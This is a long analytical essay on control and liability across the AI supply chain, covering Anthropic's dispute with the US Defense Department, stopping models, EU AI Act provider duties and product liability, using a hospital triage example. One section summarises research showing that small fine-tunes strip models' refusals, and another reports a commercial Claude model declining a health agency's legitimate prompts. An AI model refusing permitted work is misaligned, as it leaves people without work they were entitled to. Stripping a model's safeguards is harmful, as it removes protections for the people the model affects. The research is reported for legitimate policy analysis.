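A joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI would now cover less than before. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) alone or with other partners, and since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud provider. The board could not bind a third company that hosted the same model. The October agreement did create one new joint check, an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, but the panel's verdict affected payments and intellectual property, not the safety of a release.

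### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was about the power to limit the use of Claude. Since March 2025 the Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

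These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Department did with the model. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

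Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

#### The two sides' arguments

The Department's supporters argue that a military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says this creates operational uncertainty. The Department also claimed that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

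Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC on 20 November that the company barred battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He said companies that supply the Department build weapons, so they could not use such a product. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two still in dispute when the talks failed.

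Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the limits were based on knowledge of how these models behave and fail. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

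Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to such a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

Anthropic has the better argument on autonomous weapons, because a builder knows more than its customer about how often a model makes mistakes. Its argument on surveillance depends partly on a view of what the law ought to forbid, and a company has less standing to decide that for a government. However, the Department's clause would have left the Department to judge whether its own surveillance was lawful, perhaps out of public view.

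Neither version included a practical way to check. Anthropic could not have seen a breach of its own prohibitions.

#### Two courts and the other suppliers

The two designations led to opposite rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier but not to ban its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to the deployed model.

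On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this second law the Department needed only a reasonable concern, not evidence that Anthropic meant harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. The second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

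The court also relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, but Morse expects the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

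Other model builders accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios. By 1 May 2026 the Department had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Mother Jones lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia among the companies with deals, and reports that it is unclear how the Department uses AI under its contract with OpenAI.

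The magazine also cites a report that the Department asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". That request shows why a contract alone does not settle who can limit the system. A builder that gives up its contractual limits may still supply a model trained to refuse some tasks, whatever the contract allows. Such refusals occurred in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

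The government can also limit use directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

### How fast each party can stop

The Defense Department feared a sudden shutdown, but Anthropic could not have switched off a model running on systems it could not access. Whether a developer can shut down a model depends on where the model runs and who controls the connection to it.

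In the paid-access version of the hospital example, C's referral software sends A a digital key with every letter. A can cancel the key, and the next letter comes back without a score. C can shut down the referral software or block its connection to A. In the open-weight version, C can shut down the model itself, but it has to turn off the service, not just end the program. Hosting software often restarts a program that has crashed, so a program that a technician ends may be running again a minute later.

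The hospital can tell its staff to ignore the ranking at once. Replacing the ranking takes longer because people have to read the letters. The times below are rough estimates for the example.

| Who acts | What stops | Time | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, paid-access version | Scores for this hospital, or for every customer | Minutes | Each customer must find another way to work |
| A, open-weight version | Nothing | None | A can publish a warning |
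| B | Nothing directly, but B can ask C to restore an older version | Hours, or days if C kept no copy | Somebody must test the older version |
| C | The hospital's assistant | Minutes | Nurses must read the unscored letters |
| Hospital | Staff's use of the ranking | Minutes | Finding enough readers may take a day or more |

A stop by A is the least targeted, because it can affect every customer at once. If A withdrew a version that was leaking a bank's customer data, the hospital would lose its referral list in the middle of a morning. A could reduce the harm by keeping the previous model available and moving customers to it, if that model does not have the same fault.

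### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A builder that publishes its model's weights usually has no list of the people who hold them, and each holder can make more copies. This makes a recall harder than it is for a carmaker, which can trace the owners of faulty cars and doesn't have to worry about the cars being copied. The weights also work without any connection to the builder, so it cannot stop their use by revoking access.

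The builder can delete the files from its own website and ask sharing platforms to do the same. That stops new downloads from those places but doesn't affect existing copies, which any holder can upload again. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain.

Platforms could try to block new uploads by comparing files with the original, commonly by using a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy would not match. B's version would therefore pass the check even though it came from A's.

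A recall notice would still be useful against accidents. If A announced that its model misjudged small children's ages, C and the hospital would want to fix or replace it, but somebody using the model to write malicious software would ignore the notice. Approval before release matters far more for an open-weight model because the builder then gives up most of its power to limit use and all its power to stop it. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. The companies did not say publicly what the criteria are or who judges whether a model meets them.

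The loss of control benefits users in one way. Organisation A cannot cut off a hospital that runs its own copy, whether by mistake or in a dispute over terms. The Defense Department could also run its own copy so that a supplier could not shut it off, but it would then have to find and repair the model's faults itself.

### Stopping the hospital's assistant

Suppose a nurse finds two letters containing "SOB" near the bottom of the list, although both describe patients who need to see a doctor soon. She does not know whether the assistant has made two isolated mistakes or has started misjudging all such letters.

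Under a rule modelled on the offshore one, the nurse, a technician at C or an analyst at E could call an immediate stop. The medical director would hold ultimate authority and would have to decide within an hour whether to restart. At 200 letters in an eight-hour day, an hour's pause delays about 25 letters. If 34 of the day's letters are urgent, about four urgent letters will each be an hour late. That is a small harm from a false alarm, as long as the director can be reached.

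If C stops the system by cutting the service, the referral software will give every new letter a score of zero, as it does after a timeout. This would spread the fault the stop was meant to contain. C and the hospital therefore need a switch that turns the ranking off and shows letters in order of arrival.

By eleven, the director has to choose between restarting the assistant, keeping it off, and restarting it with a limit that sends every letter containing SOB to a nurse. Keeping it off can cause more harm than the fault, although it seems the cautious choice. If a nurse needs four minutes to read a letter and the nurses have six hours a day in total for this work, they can read 90 of the day's 200 letters. If the 34 urgent letters are spread evenly through the post, about 19 of them will be among the 110 left unread.

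If the fault pushes six urgent letters a day down the list, switching the assistant off delays three times as many urgent patients. This comparison slightly overstates the harm of switching it off, because an unread letter may wait a day or two, while a badly ranked one may wait for weeks. But the unread pile grows, and after five days without the assistant or any extra staff, about 550 letters would be unread, more than 90 of them urgent.

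One extra nurse on call would make it easier for the director to stop the system. Reading the 110 unread letters would take a little over seven hours, roughly one working day, so the hospital could keep the assistant off for a week at modest cost, although people reading letters all day will also miss some urgent ones. Without that nurse, the director has the authority to stop the system but a strong reason not to.

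The limit is attractive because it takes little staff time. If 12 letters a day contain SOB, a nurse needs 48 minutes to read them. The limit works only if the fault is confined to that abbreviation, so E could spend the hour running 40 old letters with other abbreviations through the assistant. If E finds a second kind of mistake, the director should keep the assistant off and call in the extra nurse. If E finds none, the error rate on such letters could still be as high as about 7.5% (3 divided by 40). The director could then reasonably restart with the limit, have a nurse read a sample of the other letters for a few days, and record the reasons in writing. Someone also has to search the earlier letters for SOB, because patients from last week may still be waiting.

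The director should make the final decision on restarting the system, as on first starting it, even if B or C believes it has fixed the fault, because neither company knows whether the clinics can absorb a sudden correction to the list. C should keep the right to shut down its own machines if somebody breaks into them, but it should call the hospital immediately.

In the paid-access version, A may stop the system without anyone at the hospital asking for it. A filter designed to catch people seeking poisons might block letters about overdoses, much as the commercial version of Claude declined some of the public health agency's prompts. The hospital would then have no scores for the patients who may need help soonest. Its contract should name someone at A who can lift a mistaken block at any hour. In the meantime, blocked letters should go to a nurse, like any other unscored letter.

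The hospital also needs to practise switching the assistant off. The Deepwater Horizon crew held its fire drills at the same time every week, excused the drilling staff, and never rehearsed abandoning the rig after a blowout. A hospital that practised only on quiet Wednesday afternoons would learn little about switching the assistant off on a Monday morning, when the weekend's letters arrive together and the medical director is in a meeting.

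## When a fine-tuner or host takes on the builder's duties

Contracts can settle who may change or stop the hospital's assistant, but the law mostly determines who must show that it is safe. That duty can shift when somebody alters the system.

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties to the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name. Organisations that only use a system have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it and telling people that AI played a part in decisions about them, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, and an organisation can become a provider under either set without having built the original system or model. The hospital example has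 so far used English health standards, but from here on it is set in an EU country.

### Three ways to become the provider of a system

A system is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list covering areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, including the law on medical devices. The hospital's assistant would probably be high-risk as a medical device, because its ranking helps decide how soon a patient sees a doctor. Its provider would have to manage risks, control data quality and write technical documentation. Before supplying the assistant, the provider would also need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

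Article 25 of the Act turns other organisations into providers. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation takes on the role if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

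Companies can agree by contract not to follow the rule on names. For example, C could sell B's assistant under its own name and agree with B in writing that B keeps the provider's duties.

Changing a system's purpose may need very little engineering. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that connects its software to a general-purpose chat system and uses that system to rank job applicants. The company has only written some instructions, without training a model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

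CERRE finds it less clear what happens when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. The same uncertainty could arise in a hospital if a secretary asks a general assistant to summarise referral letters and, a month later, a nurse asks it which ten look most urgent. The hospital may then have become the provider of a triage system without anyone deciding to build one.

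CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and companies that sell general assistants have an interest in a high threshold. The warning is still reasonable, because ordinary users such as hospital secretaries cannot run a conformity assessment.

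In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission wrote that human involvement, such as having a person check the results, "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as Data Protection Report notes. The draft also makes it harder for the makers of general systems to avoid this classification. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose, even if the terms of service exclude them, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy.

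### When an update becomes a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

CERRE illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. It is much less clear whether the retailer does so if it only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings. The vendor could also cause problems by replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer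 one.

Whether an update is a substantial modification often depends on how much the provider planned for in its assessment. B could plan to retrain the hospital's assistant every month on new letters of the same kind, and to release a version only if it missed no more urgent letters than the assessed version. Updates within that plan would not normally be substantial modifications. A broad plan takes B more work at the start but avoids repeated assessments later. Even when a new assessment is necessary, EU product guidance lets the provider reuse its earlier tests of the parts the change did not affect.

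C's faster inference software, which moved scores by about 0.01 and sent four patients a day to the slower queue, is hard to classify. If B had not planned for such a change, and it pushed the assistant's accuracy below what the Act requires, C would have made a substantial modification and so become the provider of a medical system, probably without knowing it. If B had planned for new inference software and set a limit on how far scores could move, C could have stayed within the limit and remained an ordinary supplier.

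CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification also cover changes to filters, safety thresholds and human oversight. Under this proposal, the hospital might make a substantial modification without changing the software, for instance by telling nurses to stop reading the lowest-ranked letters. The Commission was still preparing the guidelines in June 2026, so these cases remain uncertain. CERRE suggests drawing on the guidance for medical devices, which includes a flowchart and worked examples of significant and minor software changes.

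Clearer guidance would not solve the problem of systems that depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, a third uses it to set the sensitivity of a ward alarm, and a fourth allocates beds based partly on the third's output. The first system's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has made a substantial modification, and no single provider is responsible for the combination.

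Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and the people around it have clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions may work for many conventional systems but fail for AI agents. CERRE's surgical example suggests that they can also fail when several conventional systems feed into each other.

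### What the previous provider still owes

When Article 25 creates a new provider, the old one stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate closely with its successor. The amended text specifies that this cooperation includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Suppose that, in the paid-access version, A sells a general-purpose system whose terms prohibit high-risk uses, and B turns it into a medical system anyway. B becomes the provider and may lack information it needs, but A owes it no help under this rule, although A knows far more about the system's weaknesses. The exception is fair to A if A means the prohibition, but a company could use it to keep the sales while avoiding the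 work. The Commission's draft on misleading marketing would limit that, since A could become the provider of a high-risk system if it advertised hospital triage as a use.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. B would need one with C, and with A if A supplies the model. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. B therefore seems to need a written agreement even with the builder of an open-weight model, who may never have heard of B, and a standard licence would not meet that requirement.

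The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services and components. These could help a small fine-tuner negotiate with a large host, but only if the host accepts them.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products. The hospital's assistant would fall under the later date as a medical device, but under the earlier one if it sorted emergency patients, because emergency triage is a listed use.

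Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether public authorities, including public hospitals, also get the extra time. The exemption for older systems gives a hospital a reason to deploy an assistant early and then avoid changing it, although an unchanged assistant will slowly lose accuracy.

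The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Builders have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began. So A already has duties for its model, while B may have nearly two years before it must meet the requirements for the hospital's assistant.

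### One third of the original's training

B's other legal question is whether fine-tuning makes it the provider of a new model as well as of a system. The Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model presents it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

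The Commission estimates whether a change is significant from the computing used to make it. A modifier normally becomes the provider if its own training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Suppose A used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its model and B used 10²¹ to fine-tune it. The threshold is then 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times what B used. If B repeated the fine-tuning every month, its total would take more than 800 years to reach the threshold.

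Builders often keep their training figures secret. If B cannot know or estimate A's figure, it must use a third of the legal threshold for that type of model. The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

| What B knows about A's model | B becomes the model's provider above | B's 10²¹ as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁵ | 0.01% |
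| It has systemic risk, training figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.03% |
| It has no systemic risk, training figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10²² | 3% |

In this example, the limit is stricter when A's figure is unknown. A fine-tuner that used 5 × 10²⁴ calculations on A's model would be a provider if A kept its figure secret, but not if A published it. This is easy to defend as a default, though it seems odd, because a fine-tuner that dislikes the result can ask the builder for the figure.

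Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission does not specify whether several smaller modifications add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of them.

For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold must only document its own changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too. Its new provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A company that follows the voluntary code of practice for these models must also assign internal responsibility for risk. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership,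 support and monitoring, and assurance.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the one-third limit at first. No later guidance appears to have replaced that rule. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would also raise the fallback limit tenfold, so even fewer fine-tuners would count as providers of models with systemic risk.

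### How little training can change a model

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much a model's safety has changed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less.

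In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the apparent intention behind it made the difference.

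In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported weakening the refusals of 15 open-weight models by training each on a single prompt. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, went from fulfilling 13% of harmful test requests to 93%.

A rough calculation puts such training far below the one-third line. Training takes about six calculations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. Training a model with 100 billion weights on ten 500-token examples, each read five times, therefore takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations. The line for A's model is more than 600 million times higher.

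These experiments mostly measured whether a model refused harmful requests or gave hostile answers, which matters little for a tool that ranks letters. They show that a small amount of training can affect behaviour it was not meant to change, though not that B's training on clinical records would make the assistant worse at medicine. B therefore needs to test more than the skill it trained, including the handling of long letters and small children's ages, which A had already found weak.

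The Commission has reasonable grounds for basing the threshold on the number of calculations. A company can estimate that number before it starts fine-tuning, without running any safety tests. Larger models need more computing for the same amount of new data, so a limit relative to the original model's training treats fine-tuners of large and small models equally. A low limit would burden thousands of small firms with paperwork. Commission staff say in the FAQ that the high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

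That reasoning is stronger for paperwork than for safety. Someone who trains a model on little data has little to summarise, but may still have removed its restraints. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a much smaller fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but a fine-tuner could not easily predict that decision. Requiring fine-tuners to rerun a standard set of safety tests before releasing any fine-tuned version would deal with the problem more directly, and would cost a small firm far less than the full duties of a provider.

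The gap matters less for the hospital because B's assistant is high-risk, so B has to test it under the rules for systems anyway. It matters more for a company that fine-tunes a general chatbot and weakens its safeguards, because that company may be the provider of neither a high-risk system nor a new model.

When a modification stays below the line, Orrick thinks the Commission's silence implies that the original builder must still keep the documentation up to date, even for changes it did not make. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the builder what they changed. The firm therefore advises builders to include reporting duties, audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and indemnities for any fines in their licences. These terms could work in the paid-access version, but in the open-weight version A could not enforce them against unknown users. If an open-weight model has no systemic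 risk, some of these terms could also make its builder lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models, which depend on a licence that lets people modify the model freely. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety.

### Allocating duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes allocating duties according to the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Companies that design and train foundation models would have duties of transparency and safety. Companies that adapt or use the models in particular settings would manage the risks there and oversee the system.

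These principles do not depend on how much computing was used. B chooses the clinical records, can foresee that rare abbreviations may cause trouble, earns money from the assistant and has the skills to test it. All four principles therefore support making B responsible, whether it used 10²¹ calculations or a million times fewer. Teichmann's principles resemble Barrett and colleagues' rule, which assigns tasks by information and capability, but Teichmann also considers who profits.

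The principles can conflict. C controls the computers and earns money from running the assistant, but could hardly foresee that rounding would delay patients. A can foresee that people will remove an open-weight model's restraints but cannot prevent it after release, so A's duties should apply before release. Four principles give less predictable answers than a single number, so they are more useful to lawmakers designing rules than to a small firm trying to find out whether it has broken a rule.

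### Storing, running and reselling a model

A host's legal position depends on what it does with the model. Storing someone else's model files does not make a host the provider. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer uploads its model to another organisation's online repository and remains the provider.

Running the model for paying customers probably doesn't make C the provider either. The Commission considers a model to be on the market once a company offers it through a cloud service, but the provider is whoever developed it, or had it developed, and supplied it under their own name. C did not develop A's model, but it does supply services to B's high-risk system, so B and C need a written agreement.

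Selling under C's own name is riskier. If C puts its brand on B's finished assistant, Article 25 makes C the provider unless the contract allocates the duties to B. For a model alone, Orrick suggests that a company becomes the provider if it modifies the model and releases it under its own name, even if the changes fall below the one-third line. Renaming an unmodified model is probably not enough, because the definition also requires the company to have developed or commissioned the model. A compressed copy is somewhere in between, because C has altered the weights but with almost no additional training.

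A builder can also hand over its role by refusing to serve the EU. If A clearly excludes the EU market and B builds the model into a system that it sells there, the Commission considers B the provider of the model, even if B has not trained anything. A modifier's duties cover only its modification, but the Commission does not mention such a limit in this case. B could then have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen, so it should read A's licence before it starts work.

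### Frontier developers in California and New York

The leading American state laws regulate the companies that train the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a company that has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. The stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

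New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10²⁶ figure with a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have covered some companies that build cheaply on another company's work. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test.

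A's model, at 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, falls below the 10²⁶ threshold in both states but would still be subject to the EU's rules on systemic risk. Even if A had used 2 × 10²⁶, B would not become a frontier developer in California by adding 10²¹, because B itself would not have used enough computing. C and the hospital train nothing, so neither state's law applies to them in these roles. These definitions make it easy to tell which companies have duties, but they do not transfer any responsibility along the chain when someone else alters the model.

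### The hospital's assistant under EU law

The table below assumes that the assistant is a high-risk medical device and that the postponed rules are in force.

| Organisation | Open-weight version | Paid-access version |
|---|---|---|
| A, model builder | Provider of the model | Provider of the model. Must help B if it supplied a general-purpose system, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. |
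| B, fine-tuner | Provider of the assistant, but not of a new model | The same |
| C, host | Supplier to B. Becomes the provider if it rebrands the assistant without a contrary contract or substantially modifies it. | The same, though C has less to modify because A runs the model |
| Hospital, operator | User. Becomes the provider if it changes the assistant's purpose or substantially modifies it. | The same |

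In the open-weight version, B is the provider of the assistant because it developed the system and supplied it under its own name. A's model has systemic risk, so the exemptions for open-source models do not apply, and A must document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it. Without this requirement, B would have to rely on whatever A chose to publish.

In the paid-access version, A keeps the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so A might count as the modifier and should ask B for a description of the clinical records.

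A's overnight updates are a harder case. If A replaces the model behind the assistant and accuracy falls, somebody may have substantially modified B's system. Treating A as the new provider would be unworkable, because one update could make it the provider of thousands of high-risk systems at once. Making B responsible for obtaining a fixed version of the model and testing later versions would be more sensible. The Commission's guidelines should settle who is responsible, since B cannot prevent an update that A forces on every customer.

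The hospital is most likely to become a provider by widening the assistant's use. CERRE leaves open whether a retailer that starts using its recruitment system for every kind of job has substantially modified it. The hospital's case would be clearer if a manager added the children's clinic, because B's assessment covered only adults. The hospital would then become the provider of its altered system, and B would no longer be responsible for it as provider. B would still have to hand over its documentation and explain the known faults. B presumably could not refuse by arguing that it had ruled out high-risk uses, because its assistant was already high-risk.

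The duties would then belong to an organisation that cannot retrain the model and probably has nobody who knows how to carry out a conformity assessment. B could easily prevent this by having the software reject any letter about a patient under 18 and send it to a nurse.

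## Who pays when a shared system causes harm

Regulators use the AI Act's duties to decide whom to inspect and fine, but those duties do not compensate a patient. Suppose the hospital's assistant ranks letters containing SOB too low for several months. A breathless woman who needed an appointment within days waits six weeks and suffers permanent heart damage. She has never heard of A, B or C. Whether any of them must pay her depends on what she has to prove, and against whom.

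### Fault, defects and sharing the bill

Under fault liability, or negligence, the patient must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. She might argue that a careful fine-tuner would have tested common abbreviations. If B shows that its testing matched good practice, she loses, however dangerous the assistant was.

Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. The maker then pays even if it was careful and tested the product thoroughly. The usual justification is that the maker profits from the product and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Strict liability falls on makers and, in some cases, sellers. The hospital only used the assistant, so a claim against it would normally depend on fault.

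Even under strict liability, the parties can dispute whether the assistant is defective, because a tool that is sometimes wrong is not necessarily defective. At a threshold of 0.80, the assistant misses four urgent letters a day. If nurses working alone would miss six, B can argue that the assistant is as safe as anyone could expect, and a patient whose letter was among the four may receive no compensation. The patient with the SOB letter has a better case, since a patient would expect a medical tool to read a routine medical abbreviation.

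When several organisations are jointly and severally liable for the same harm, the patient may recover everything from any one of them. The one that pays can then claim contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. Contracts can change how the organisations divide the cost through an indemnity. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify C, C can pass its share to the hospital, but the patient can still sue C. The indemnity also protects C only to the extent that the hospital can pay.

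### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, so a patient harmed by a version of the assistant that B released in November 2026 may have weaker rights than one harmed by a version released in January 2027.

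The new rules count software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that their preamble treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. B is the manufacturer of the assistant. If a defect in A's model made the assistant defective, A can also be liable as the maker of a component, but B remains liable, so the patient does not have to work out which company caused the problem.

C's position is less certain. The Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and hosting plausibly qualifies. The Directive does not list the hospital as a liable party as long as it only uses the assistant. But a hospital group that builds a tool for its own use, as the Californian physicians did with their message sorter, would count as a manufacturer in the EU.

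The Directive exempts free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist, but it is less clear whether it protects a company that gives away model weights to attract paying customers, because the Directive recognises that a business can supply something commercially without charging for it. If A is exempt, B is still responsible for the model inside its own product.

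#### Companies that modify a product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. If product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial change, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

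Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company should become the new manufacturer for liability exactly when it becomes the new provider under the AI Act. Companies would then not have to apply two tests to the same change. But if courts used the Commission's one-third rule as the threshold, a fine-tuner could remove a model's restraints for a few dollars without becoming its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by proposing a different threshold that combines the amount of computing with a check on whether the change created or increased a risk.

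In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) also argues against treating fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang sees it as changing what a model can do, and would base liability on control over those abilities, with duties to disclose risks and keep records. The dispute matters little to the breathless patient, because B made the assistant and is liable as its manufacturer either way. It matters more when a company alters somebody else's model and passes it on under the original name.

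#### What the patient has to prove

The cause of the SOB fault is in B's training records, which the patient has never seen. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order B to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If B fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

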